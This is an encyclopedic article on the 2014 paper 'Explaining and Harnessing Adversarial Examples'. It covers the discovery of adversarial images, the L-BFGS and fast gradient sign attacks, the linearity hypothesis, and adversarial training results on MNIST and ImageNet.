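# "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014): origin, contents and early reception

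## From the 2013 discovery to the 2014 paper

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) is a machine learning paper by Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy, three researchers at Google. It concerns a fault in image recognition programs. Someone who knows how such a program works can alter a picture it recognises correctly, too slightly for a person to notice, and make the program give a wrong answer, often with near certainty. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the change is called a perturbation. Szegedy, Goodfellow and five others had described the fault a year earlier. The 2014 paper proposed that it occurs because the programs behave too much like simple linear formulas. It also introduced a much faster way to produce adversarial examples and a training method that uses them.

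An image classifier takes in a picture as a list of numbers, one or more for each pixel, and returns a probability for each possible label. The label with the highest probability is its prediction, and that probability is its confidence. The output depends on the classifier's weights, a large set of adjustable numbers. To set them, engineers choose a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label falls, and compute its gradient, the rate at which the loss would change with a small change in each weight. Training moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss, many thousands of times. Backpropagation, the standard routine for computing gradients, can also compute how the loss changes with each pixel while the weights stay fixed. This gradient shows how to alter the picture to raise or lower the loss.

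Softmax regression is the simplest classifier discussed here. For each label k, it computes a score, s_k = w_k·x + b_k, which is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant. It then turns the scores into probabilities by p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ_j exp(s_j). The boundary between any two labels is flat. Neural networks stack several layers of such sums, with a non-linear step between them. Most of the 2014 experiments used maxout networks, in which each unit computes several linear functions of its input and passes on the largest. Two image datasets recur throughout. MNIST contains 784-pixel grey images of handwritten digits, with 60,000 for training and a separate set for testing. ImageNet is a much larger collection of labelled photographs and was the usual benchmark for computer vision at the time.

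### How the effect came to light

Dragomir Anguelov, who led the small Google team on which Szegedy worked, said in the Weights & Biases podcast interview *Drago Anguelov* that the discovery of adversarial examples came out of a failed attempt to build an object detector. Their director, Hartmut Neven, had proposed finding the cat in a photograph by running backpropagation from the label "cat" down to the pixels. The pixels that responded most should have marked out the cat. Szegedy tried it and reported that it did not work. The picture hardly changed, but the network gave it another label, such as "giraffe". Google's training software was hard to debug then, and Szegedy spent perhaps two months looking for a mistake. The team accepted that the networks themselves were behaving this way only after the same thing happened on MNIST.

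Szegedy dates the discovery to 2011. In an interview with Scale AI, he says he left it unpublished for almost two years because he was "too lazy to publish it". He and his manager had considered a paper with a title like *Blind Spots in Neural Networks* but never wrote it. Then Wojciech Zaremba of New York University suggested combining several odd findings about neural networks in a joint paper. Other contributors dropped out because they thought their findings weren't interesting enough, and most of the remaining paper was about adversarial examples. Szegedy says he would have put adversarial examples in the title had he known this would happen. The paper, by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, appeared in December 2013 as *Intriguing properties of neural networks*.

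Anguelov dates the same episode to "2013 or so", which conflicts with Szegedy's date of 2011. Both men were speaking years afterwards. 2011 seems more likely, because Szegedy's account is more detailed, mentioning a drawer and an abandoned paper, and Anguelov was openly guessing. The earliest firm date is that of the published paper.

Researchers had attacked trained classifiers before. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues treated spam filtering as a game between the filter and a spammer who rewrites messages to get past it. Earlier in 2013, in *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time*, Battista Biggio and colleagues used gradients to disguise malicious PDF files from several kinds of classifier, including neural networks. Those attacks belonged to computer security, where researchers expect an opponent. The Google group's finding looked more like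 a fact about perception, because some of the best networks then available could no longer recognise photographs that seemed untouched.

### The L-BFGS attack

By the time of the 2013 paper the accident had become a method. Let x be a picture made up of n pixel values between 0 and 1, and let l be a wrong label of the attacker's choosing. The attacker wants the smallest perturbation r that makes the classifier C answer l:

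minimise ‖r‖² subject to C(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here ‖r‖² is the sum of the squared changes to the pixels. The last condition keeps every pixel value within the range from black to white, so the result is still a valid image.

The awkward part is the condition C(x + r) = l. A predicted label jumps from one value to another with nothing in between, so a gradient cannot indicate which way to go. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced the condition with a penalty that changes smoothly. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, lightly adapted, the new problem is:

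minimise c·‖r‖² + cost(x + r, l) subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

The loss is now computed for the wrong label l, so it is low when the network gives l a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the perturbation is weighted against this loss. If c is large, the perturbation stays tiny and the label does not change, while if c is small, the label changes but the perturbation is larger than necessary. A line search tries different values of c and keeps the one that gives the adversarial example closest to the original.

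For each value of c, an optimisation routine called L-BFGS has to solve the whole problem. It works in repeated steps, using recent gradients to estimate how the function curves, and the "box-constrained" version used here keeps every pixel within its limits. The procedure would find the true minimum if the loss function had a single valley. Neural networks have loss functions with many valleys, so the perturbation is very small but not provably the smallest. The method also needs a lot of computation, because each altered picture takes several runs of the optimiser, with many gradient computations per run.

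### What the attack found

Szegedy and colleagues report that for every network they studied and every picture they tried, they could find a very similar picture that the network got wrong. The best-known examples come from AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012. AlexNet correctly labelled the original pictures, which include a school bus and a dog, but it labelled every altered version "ostrich, Struthio camelus", even though the alterations are not visible. Szegedy and colleagues say they chose these examples strictly at random, which makes them stronger evidence than a few hand-picked failures would be. The size of the changes alone cannot explain the failures. A network trained on MNIST digits still got about half of them right when random noise made them hard for a person to read, but it got none of the adversarial digits right, although a person could read those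 easily.

Transfer, the tendency of an adversarial example made for one model to fool another, was more surprising. To test whether it depended on shared training data, the researchers split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images and trained networks on each. They then made adversarial examples against a network trained on the first half and tested them on a network of the same design trained on the second. It misclassified 5.9% of them. When the researchers enlarged the same perturbations to about one and a half times their size, the error rate rose to 43%.

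The first of these numbers is only a little more than double the 2.4% error produced by random noise of the same strength. But the L-BFGS attack is designed to stop just past the boundary of the network it targets, so a second network whose boundary is slightly further away will still answer correctly. The 43% error from the stretched perturbations is therefore more informative. Random noise stretched in the same way produced an error of only 2.7%, so the transfer between networks depended on the direction of the perturbation. Stretched perturbations also gave error rates from 22% to 50% across the other pairs of networks trained on opposite halves of the data, which shows that networks with no training images in common still shared some weaknesses.

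Szegedy and colleagues also tried training on adversarial examples. They kept a pool of them, continually replaced part of it with new ones made against the current network, and mixed the pool into the ordinary training data. A small network with two hidden layers of 100 units reached a test error below 1.2% on MNIST. The same network reached 1.6% with weight decay alone (a penalty on large weights) and around 1.3% with dropout, which switches off random units during training, so the gain was small. Training improved only when they made adversarial examples for the outputs of each layer, and not just for the images. Each refresh of the pool also meant running L-BFGS again. Goodfellow and colleagues later remarked that the amount of computation made it hard to experiment much, and that nobody had shown that the procedure could beat dropout on a leading benchmark.

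### Explanations before December 2014

The existence of adversarial examples was puzzling because the networks did well on test images they had never seen, so they had not simply memorised their training data. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in "pockets" of the input space, regions so improbable that random sampling almost never lands in one. Yet the pockets would have to be everywhere, since the attack found one beside every picture. They suggested that adversarial examples might be dense in the way the rational numbers are. The rationals take up no length on the number line, and a number picked at random is almost surely not rational, but there is a rational number as close as you like to any point. They admitted that they did not know how often adversarial examples occur.

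Other results in the same paper are hard to reconcile with this picture. The models attacked on MNIST included plain softmax classifiers, and these failed too. For the one with the lightest weight decay, the average distortion needed to bring accuracy to zero was 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. For the network with two hidden layers of 100 units, it was 0.058. The linear model was thus about as easy to fool as the deep one. But a softmax classifier has no room for pockets. Its boundaries are flat, so each label occupies one unbroken region, and a straight line that leaves the region never re-enters it. An intricate boundary therefore could not explain the linear model's failure, and it would be odd if two models that failed so similarly did so for quite different reasons. The 2014 paper starts from this point.

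Szegedy and colleagues also examined instability, by calculating an upper limit on how much each layer of a network can magnify a small change in its input. Low limits would guarantee that small perturbations stay small. The limits they found for AlexNet were high, which shows only that large magnification has not been ruled out.

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, found this unpersuasive. Shalizi presented the paper to a reading group there on 13 November 2014, five weeks before Goodfellow and colleagues released theirs, and later posted the slides as *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers* (2014). One objection in the slides is that a ceiling of this kind describes the whole network, while the failures happen around particular pictures. Shalizi also wondered whether the networks were doing just what their designers had trained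 them to do. Training rewards correct answers at millions of separate points, with wide gaps between them, and does not reward smooth behaviour in the gaps.

David Choi, a member of the audience, asked whether this might be a generic phenomenon in very high dimensions, which was the suggestion closest to what followed. Most of the volume of a solid body with many dimensions lies close to its surface. For example, shrinking the radius of a ball by 1% in 784 dimensions, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, leaves about 0.04% of its original volume. If the region that a classifier assigns to a label is similar, nearly every point in it is close to a boundary. Random noise could still be harmless, because a random step in 784 dimensions moves very little in any given direction.

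Choi's idea concerns where the volume of a region lies, while the 2014 paper's concerns how small changes add up in a linear model. Choi's idea also assumes that real pictures are spread roughly evenly through their region, which is doubtful. Both ideas attribute the problem to the number of dimensions, and neither depends on anything specific to deep networks. Shalizi did not post the notes until August 2019, so there is no reason to think that the Google group knew of the remark.

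Shalizi also asked what adversarial examples would look like for other classifiers, and thought someone should try the attack on a support vector machine, a standard method before deep learning. Biggio and colleagues had already done this in 2013, with MNIST digits among their examples. Research on such attacks in computer security was evidently not yet connected to the work in deep learning.

Shixiang Gu and Luca Rigazio looked for a defence in *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, presented at a workshop in December 2014. They first tried cleaning the input with a denoising autoencoder, a network trained to remove noise from pictures, and it removed much of the perturbation. But when they attacked the autoencoder and the classifier together as one network, even smaller perturbations fooled it. They then proposed adding a penalty during training that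 discourages each layer from reacting strongly to small changes, an idea that follows from the previous year's instability analysis. The penalty made networks harder to fool without much loss of accuracy. Goodfellow and colleagues cite the work as a first step, and comment that no model had yet resisted adversarial perturbation while keeping state-of-the-art accuracy on clean inputs.

### Authorship and publication

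Szegedy and Goodfellow are the only people who co-wrote both papers. In 2013 Szegedy was at Google and Goodfellow was at the University of Montreal. A year later Goodfellow was also at Google. An editor's note to *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, his article for the website KDnuggets, describes him as a student of Yoshua Bengio who had become a Google research scientist. Shlens, the third author, had not contributed to the few earlier publications on the subject. The 2014 paper thanks Ilya Sutskever, who co-wrote the 2013 paper, for discussions.

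In an interview for the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Ian Goodfellow*), Goodfellow said he at first thought of adversarial examples mostly as a sign of a big problem with machine learning, and wanted to close the gap between how models and people respond to them. He later came to regard the security of deployed systems as the main issue.

Szegedy and colleagues presented their paper at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2014, and the new paper went to the same conference the following year. ICLR (2015) set a deadline of just before midnight Pacific time on 19 December 2014, and the new paper appeared on the preprint server arXiv on 20 December. Reviewers had until 9 February to report, and authors had until 27 February to post a first response. The organisers sent decisions on 20 March 2015, and the third arXiv version of the paper has the same date.

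The organisers accepted the paper for the main conference as a poster, not a talk. It was shown on board 20 at the Hilton San Diego on 9 May 2015, from 10:30 am to 1:30 pm. The poster format is weak evidence of how they judged the paper, since the paper that introduced Adam, later one of the field's most widely used training algorithms, was a poster in the same session. Goodfellow also had a paper on a different subject, written with Oriol Vinyals, among that year's talks. Gu and Rigazio presented their defence at the workshop session on 8 May.

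An earlier draft of *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* has a section on "fooling examples", inputs such as pure noise that belong to no class but that a model still labels with confidence. In the final version, this material is in an appendix under the name "rubbish class examples", with an acknowledgement that the idea of a rubbish class was much older.

The final version also leaves out an experiment. In the draft, Goodfellow and colleagues added the perturbation computed for one digit to a different digit, and a maxout network misclassified 47.2% of the results, with an average confidence of 93.0%. They presented this as a test of the prediction that a perturbation made for one picture should work on others if its direction matters more than the place it starts from. The published summary still lists the conclusion that adversarial perturbations generalise across different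 clean examples, but without the experiment that had supported it.

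## The linear argument and the one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the linear case first and then extend it, since a linear classifier was about as easy to fool as a deep network. Digital images usually store each pixel value in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels of brightness, so they lose any detail finer than 1/255 of the range from black to white. If two pictures differ by less than this at every pixel, a classifier has no good reason to respond to the difference, because an image file could not have recorded it. As long as the classes are well separated, the classifier should give x and x + η the same label whenever no element of the perturbation η is larger than some small number ε. This cap is called the max-norm limit.

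### Many small changes in a linear model

For the altered picture, the output of a linear model with n inputs is

w·(x + η) = w·x + w·η

The perturbation therefore adds w·η to the output. Each pixel contributes its own term, w_i η_i, so the attacker can choose the best change for each pixel separately. To push the output up, the attacker raises the pixel by ε if its weight is positive and lowers it by ε if its weight is negative. In symbols, η = ε sign(w), where sign(w) replaces every weight with +1 or −1. (The paper prints this as η = sign(w), but its next step needs the ε.) The output then rises by

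w·η = ε(|w_1| + … + |w_n|) = εmn

where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The limit on each pixel stays the same however many pixels there are, but the total keeps growing.

Suppose a linear model has 784 inputs, one for each pixel of an MNIST digit, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and ε is 0.25. Changing one pixel by ε moves the output by only 0.025, but changing all 784 in the directions that lower the output reduces it by 19.6. In logistic regression, the two-label version of softmax regression, a score of 10 gives one label a probability of 99.995%. Subtracting 19.6 from that score lowers that probability to below 0.01%.

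Random changes of the same size do far less, because most of them cancel. If a coin toss decides the direction for each pixel, the total averages zero and has a standard deviation of εm√n, which is 0.025 × 28 = 0.7 in this example. Aligned changes are thus √n times as powerful as typical random ones, and the gap widens with the size of the picture:

| Number of inputs | Shift from aligned changes | Typical shift from random signs | Ratio |
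|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.25 | 10 |
| 784 (MNIST digit) | 19.6 | 0.7 | 28 |
| 3,072 (colour picture, 32 × 32) | 76.8 | 1.4 | 55 |
| 150,528 (colour picture, 224 × 224) | 3,763 | 9.7 | 388 |

This would account for the 2013 finding that noise disrupts networks much less than adversarial perturbations do. Goodfellow and colleagues call the effect "accidental steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside a picture. A linear model responds only to the part of its input that lines up with its weights, so a faint pattern that lines up well can outweigh a much stronger one that does not.

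The table keeps the weights at 0.1 throughout, so it overstates how fast the aligned shift grows with the number of inputs, n. As Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues point out in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018), a unit with more inputs usually has smaller weights. Engineers normally start training with weights of typical size 1/√n, so that signals stay roughly the same size from layer to layer. With such weights, the aligned shift grows like √n, whereas Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy predicted that it would grow like n. The random shift then stays roughly constant, so the ratio between them is still √n. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for most standard feedforward networks at the start of training. In their experiments it persisted after training, but strong regularisation (penalties that limit the network's response)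 weakened and eventually removed it.

More recent experiments also link vulnerability to the number of inputs. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same high-resolution pictures to several smaller sizes and attacked a range of networks at each size. Attacks needed less distortion at higher resolutions. They also found that real image classes occupy smaller regions of the input space as resolution rises, which is a problem for explanations like Choi's that need the pictures to be spread out. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

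The algebra shows that a large shift in the score is possible, but not that the label will change. A picture whose score is 30 on the correct side of the boundary keeps its label after a shift of 19.6. Experiments are needed to show whether the shift is large enough to change the label.

### From linear models to neural networks

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that designers make neural networks nearly linear, though not completely so. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) passes on a positive input unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. Maxout units are also built from linear pieces. The LSTM, a design for sequences such as text, is also meant to behave very linearly. Older networks use sigmoid units, whose S-shaped response is flat at both ends, but engineers carefully tune them to stay mostly in the steep middle, which is nearly straight. Designers make these choices because near-linear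 units are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues hypothesize that the same choices make networks "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation".

If so, an attack that works on a linear model should also damage a network. Let J(θ, x, y) be the loss, which the paper calls the cost, for a network with weights θ, a picture x and the correct label y. For small changes to the picture, a straight-line approximation gives

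J(θ, x + η, y) ≈ J(θ, x, y) + η·∇x J(θ, x, y)

where ∇x J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. This is the linear problem again, with the gradient in place of w, so it has the same solution:

η = ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y))

Goodfellow and colleagues named this the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. (They write that they linearise around the current value of θ, which must be a slip, since θ stays fixed and the picture changes.) The attacker gets the gradient for every pixel by backpropagation, keeps only the signs, multiplies them by ε and adds the result to the picture. A pixel with a gradient of 0.5 changes by the same amount as one with a gradient of 0.002. The limit applies to each pixel separately, so leaving one unchanged would not allow a larger change to another.

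FGSM computes one gradient, while the L-BFGS attack computes many, because FGSM fixes the size of the perturbation in advance and treats the gradient as constant over the whole step. Carlini and Wagner stress in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM was designed to be fast rather than to find the closest adversarial example. It also does not guarantee that the network will misclassify the altered image.

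L-BFGS also lets the attacker choose the wrong label, whereas FGSM only makes the right label less likely, without controlling which label replaces it. On ImageNet, which has many similar classes, the resulting mistake can be uninteresting. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Samy Bengio, 2016) gives the example of a network that mistakes one breed of sled dog for another. A small change to FGSM lets the attacker choose the label. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the desired label l and takes a step that reduces this loss, giving x − ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, l)). With the attacks that Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used, choosing the label required only modestly more distortion, and the extra amount shrank as resolution rose.

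For logistic regression, FGSM is exact, meaning that no other perturbation within the limit increases the loss more. This is because the loss depends on the image only through the score w·x + b, so its gradient always points along w or directly against it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. The attack adds the same perturbation to every 3 and its negative to every 7. The pattern is made up of the signs of the model's weights, and a person looking at it would not guess that it had anything to do with 3s and 7s.

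A network's gradient at an input x is exact only at x, so FGSM works well only where that gradient also predicts the loss nearby. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain this limitation in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, lecture notes that strongly discourage using FGSM for serious attacks or defences. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the path from an image to its FGSM version tends to cross many of the linear pieces that make up a network. This contradicts a strict reading of the linear approximation, although neighbouring pieces could still have similar gradients.

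Because the linear approximation is inexact, an attacker can lower accuracy further by taking many small steps and recomputing the gradient each time. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) tested this on Inception v3, an ImageNet network, with every step directed towards the label to which the network had initially assigned the lowest probability. Changing each pixel by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255 reduced accuracy from 78.3% to 0.7%. Plain FGSM left it above 30%, so a single step misses many adversarial examples within the same limit.

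### The panda

The paper's best-known figure applies FGSM to a photograph of a panda. The classifier, GoogLeNet, is an ImageNet network that Szegedy and others had described earlier in 2014. It labels the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After the attack, with ε = 0.007, it labels the picture "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, though the two pictures look identical. The network's modest confidence in the original may have made it easier to fool, but the attack pushed the picture well past the decision boundary, since the network would have been unsure of a picture that had only just crossed it.

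Between the two photographs, the figure shows the sign pattern alone, which looks like coloured static. GoogLeNet labels it "nematode", a kind of worm, with 8.2% confidence. The network gives the label "gibbon" only when the pattern is combined with the panda, so the pattern is evidently not a faint picture of a gibbon. The pattern shown alone is about 140 times as strong as the version added to the photograph, and a strictly linear classifier would almost certainly classify so strong an input with extreme confidence. GoogLeNet's low confidence implies that it is close to linear only over a limited range, which suggests a limit to the linear account.

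The caption connects ε = 0.007 with the precision argument by equating it with the smallest bit of an 8-bit image after GoogLeNet has converted the pixels to real numbers. On a scale from 0 to 1, one level of brightness would be 0.0039, so the converted pixels probably run from about −1 to 1, where one level is 0.0078. Goodfellow later added, in the KDnuggets article, that the change was made to the 32-bit numbers that go into the network and is too small to alter the 8-bit version of the picture used for publication. These descriptions do not fit together perfectly, because ordinary rounding would register a change of nearly one level. Goodfellow does not explain how the picture was converted back to 8 bits.

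If the later note is right, the published "gibbon" file has the same pixel values as the original panda. The figure then illustrates the first premise very clearly, since the network gives different answers to inputs that an 8-bit image cannot distinguish, but it is a poor example of a practical attack because the attacker would have to supply the 32-bit numbers directly. FGSM does not depend on 32-bit input, however. Kurakin and colleagues used whole-number pixel values, as in an ordinary image file, and a change of 2 levels out of 255 was enough to halve Inception v3's accuracy. Many of their altered pictures still fooled the network after they had printed them and photographed the printouts with a phone. The panda example may be less robust, since *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision* (2018) reproduces it as an attack with only limited power to fool a model after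 geometric transformations.

The panda is also only one picture, and the 2014 paper gives no error rate for ImageNet. Two years later, Kurakin and colleagues measured one for Inception v3. FGSM raised the error rate from roughly 22% to about 63% to 69%, and it stayed in that range as ε rose from 2 to 32. In a linear model, multiplying ε by sixteen would multiply the shift in the output by sixteen, so the nearly constant error rate is another sign that the linear approximation fails at fairly small ε.

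### Error rates, and whether 0.25 is small

Goodfellow and colleagues did measure error rates on two smaller datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. None of the models in this table had any defence:

| Model | Dataset | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence in the wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
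| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

Guessing at random among ten labels would be wrong 90% of the time, so the attack made the two maxout networks about as inaccurate as random guessing, yet they were almost certain of their wrong answers. Softmax regression did much worse than guessing, as one would expect if FGSM works best against linear models.

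Goodfellow and colleagues count the success of such a crude method as evidence for their explanation. They also report that rotating the input by a small angle towards the gradient reliably works. These results show that a network's gradient at one point remains informative some distance away, which would be surprising if the network's response were highly nonlinear over that distance. It is harder to establish whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples.

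The values of ε also need justification. The CIFAR-10 pixels had a standard deviation of roughly 0.5 after preprocessing, so a change of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. On MNIST, where pixels run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.25 is about 64 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. This is larger than the precision of the data, and it adds visible grey speckle to the digit.

The paper justifies the MNIST perturbation separately in a footnote. MNIST images are essentially binary, with each pixel roughly encoding "ink" or "no ink", so a classifier should cope with changes of 0.25 in either direction, and people can read the altered digits without difficulty. This is a good defence, because on a purely black-and-white digit no blank pixel ends up above 0.25 and no inked pixel below 0.75, so rounding each pixel to 0 or 1 would restore the original exactly. A classifier that gets 99.9% of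 such digits wrong therefore has a real fault. But it is failing to ignore visible clutter, which is less startling than the panda example.

How small the change looks also depends on how one measures it. The straight-line distance between a digit and its FGSM version is 0.25 × √784 = 7. In the slides for his talk *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy*, Goodfellow (2017) shows three perturbations of length 3.96, one of which turns the example into a member of another class, and comments, "This is actually small. We typically use 7!" A perturbation of length 7 could therefore rewrite a digit if the attacker could concentrate it on a few pixels. The max-norm limit of 0.25 prevents this, because turning a blank pixel into ink requires a change of 1.

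The FGSM formula can produce pixel values below 0 or above 1, which the 2013 L-BFGS attack ruled out. CleverHans, a software library of attacks, can optionally clip such values back into the valid range, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). On digits that are nearly all 0s and 1s, clipping could cancel about half of the changes, and would cut the shift of 19.6 in the worked example to about 10. Without clipping, FGSM's average distortion at ε = 0.25 is about four times what L-BFGS needed to bring a softmax classifier's accuracy to zero.

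## Training on adversarial examples and the other remedies tested

FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image, so a network can train on fresh adversarial examples at every step. The L-BFGS attack had been too slow for this. Goodfellow and colleagues begin with logistic regression, where FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly and a single formula describes the effect of training on it.

### Logistic regression and weight decay

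Let the label y be 1 or −1, and let the model give label 1 the probability 1/(1 + exp(−(w·x + b))). The margin, y(w·x + b), is positive when the model is right and grows with its confidence. Ordinary training minimises the average of

ζ(−y(w·x + b)), where ζ(z) = log(1 + exp(z))

The function ζ is close to zero when z is very negative and close to z when z is large. The loss is therefore almost zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one.

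The attacker wants to make the margin as small as possible. The best perturbation within the limit is η = −εy sign(w), which lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the magnitudes of the weights. Adversarial training therefore minimises the average of

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b))

The paper prints this as ζ(y(ε‖w‖₁ − w·x − b)), which is correct only for y = 1. For y = −1, the first term becomes −ε‖w‖₁, so the perturbation would lower the loss. The mistake seems to come from the preceding sentence, which gives the sign of the gradient as −sign(w) for both labels. It can't have affected the experiment on 3s and 7s, because an attack that lowered the loss on one of the two digits could not have raised the error rate to 99%.

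The formula resembles L1 weight decay, which minimises ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁ for some constant λ, but adversarial training puts the penalty inside ζ. In the earlier example of 784 weights of size 0.1, ‖w‖₁ is 78.4 and an ε of 0.25 lowers the margin by 19.6. If a picture has a margin of 10, its adversarial loss is 9.6. If the margin is 30, the loss is about 0.00003, and making the weights smaller would barely reduce it. Weight decay with λ = 0.25 adds 19.6 in both cases, however confident the model is. But the adversarial penalty fades only if the model can reach large margins. A model too simple to fit its training data will fit them even worse under adversarial training.

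With more than two labels, weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more, because it treats the score for each label as if the attacker could perturb it separately. A single perturbation usually cannot line up with the weights of every label at once. Goodfellow and colleagues expect the overestimate to be larger still in deep networks. Their maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25, but L1 weight decay on the first layer was too strong even at λ = 0.0025, and left the error on the training set above 5%. Smaller values allowed training to succeed but did not improve test accuracy. This is evidence that weight decay cannot replace adversarial training for improving accuracy on ordinary digits. The paper does not report how the networks with weight decay performed under attack by FGSM or any other method.

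### Adversarial training of a maxout network

A linear model cannot give the same answer everywhere near one training picture and a different answer everywhere near another, because its score changes at a constant rate in between. A network with a hidden layer can. The universal approximation theorem guarantees that such a network, if it has enough units, can represent essentially any function as closely as one likes. It does not guarantee that training will find the right function, and ordinary training never asks for resistance to attack. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore add it to the objective:

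J̃(θ, x, y) = αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇x J(θ, x, y)), y)

They set α to 0.5, which gives clean and adversarial examples equal weight. This first guess worked well enough that they did not try other values. They always computed the adversarial examples from the current weights, so the attack changed as the network learned.

The experiments used the "permutation invariant" version of MNIST, in which the network has no information about which pixels are neighbours. A maxout network trained with dropout had a test error of 0.94%, and adding adversarial training reduced it to 0.84%. The network still misclassified some adversarial versions of its training digits, which suggested that it was too small, so Goodfellow and colleagues increased each layer from 240 units to 1,600.

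They also changed the stopping rule. The original maxout recipe ends training once the error on a held-out validation set has gone 100 epochs (passes through the training data) without improving. With adversarial training, that error levelled off while the error on adversarial versions of the validation digits kept changing, so they used the adversarial error to choose the number of epochs. They then retrained on all 60,000 digits. Four of five runs, which differed only in their random seeds, had a test error of 0.77% and the fifth had 0.83%, for an average of 0.782%. Without adversarial training, the large network overfitted slightly and had an error of 1.14%.

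The MNIST test set has 10,000 images, so these percentages correspond to small numbers of digits:

| Network | Adversarial training | Test error | Wrong digits out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 units per layer | No | 0.94% | 94 |
| 240 units per layer | Yes | 0.84% | 84 |
| 1,600 units per layer | No | 1.14% | 114 |
| 1,600 units per layer | Yes (average of five runs) | 0.782% | 78 |

If a network gets about 90 digits wrong, a different random sample of 10,000 would typically change that count by 9 or 10. The difference between two networks tested on separate samples has a standard deviation of about 13. The small network's improvement of 10 digits is within this range, while the large network's improvement of 36 is more than two and a half times the standard deviation. But the large network without adversarial training is a weak baseline, since it did worse than the small one. The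 best adversarially trained network beats the best ordinary one by 16 digits, which could be chance. All the networks were tested on the same images, so the true uncertainty is probably smaller, but calculating it would require knowing which digits each network got wrong.

Goodfellow and colleagues describe 0.782% as the best published result on this version of MNIST, but say it is statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% achieved earlier by deep Boltzmann machines fine-tuned with dropout. The result does show that adversarial training can improve on dropout alone on a leading benchmark, which the 2013 experiment had not shown.

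The fast gradient sign attack uses the sign function, which is flat except at zero, where it jumps, so gradient descent cannot take account of how the attack will change when the weights change. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy also tried attacks that add the scaled gradient or rotate the image slightly towards it. These do not have this problem, but training on them improved accuracy much less than training on the sign attack. Perturbing the hidden layers, which had worked best in 2013, was usually worse than perturbing the image. Maxout units have no upper limit on their output, and the networks learned to produce outputs so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered.

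### Resistance to attack

Adversarial training reduced the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. The network's average confidence in its remaining mistakes was still high, at 81.4%. Its weights also became visibly more localised and easier to interpret.

Goodfellow and colleagues also tested each network on adversarial examples made for the other. The adversarially trained network had an error rate of 19.6% on examples made for the original network, while the original had an error rate of 40.9% on examples made for the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network was clearly more robust, but its error rate was slightly lower, at 17.9%, on examples made using its own weights. This is surprising because an attacker who knows a network's weights should do more damage than one who has only a different network to work with. On 10,000 images, a gap of this size is unlikely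 to be chance. Goodfellow and colleagues do not comment on it, but it turned out to be an early sign of a weakness in one-step training.

### Noise, ensembles and other kinds of model

The other remedies each tested a different idea about what makes networks vulnerable. All the error rates below are for FGSM on MNIST with ε = 0.25:

| Model | Error rate | Average confidence in wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
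| Maxout network, no defence | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Maxout network, adversarial training | 17.9% | 81.4% |
| Maxout network, trained with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Maxout network, trained with uniform noise between −ε and ε | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | 91.1% | not given |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | 97.5% | not given |
| Shallow RBF network | 55.4% | 1.2% |

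The noise experiments were controls that tested whether training on any altered pictures would work as well as training on adversarial examples. Noise hardly helped because, as the linear explanation predicts, a noisy digit is usually no harder to classify than a clean one and is sometimes easier. Goodfellow and colleagues describe adversarial training as a search through all the noisy versions of a picture for the few that are hard to classify. Kurakin and colleagues found that noise also failed on ImageNet. Their Inception v3 network trained with random-sign noise had an accuracy of 32.7% under FGSM at ε = 16 (out of 255), slightly below the 36.7% of a network with no such training.

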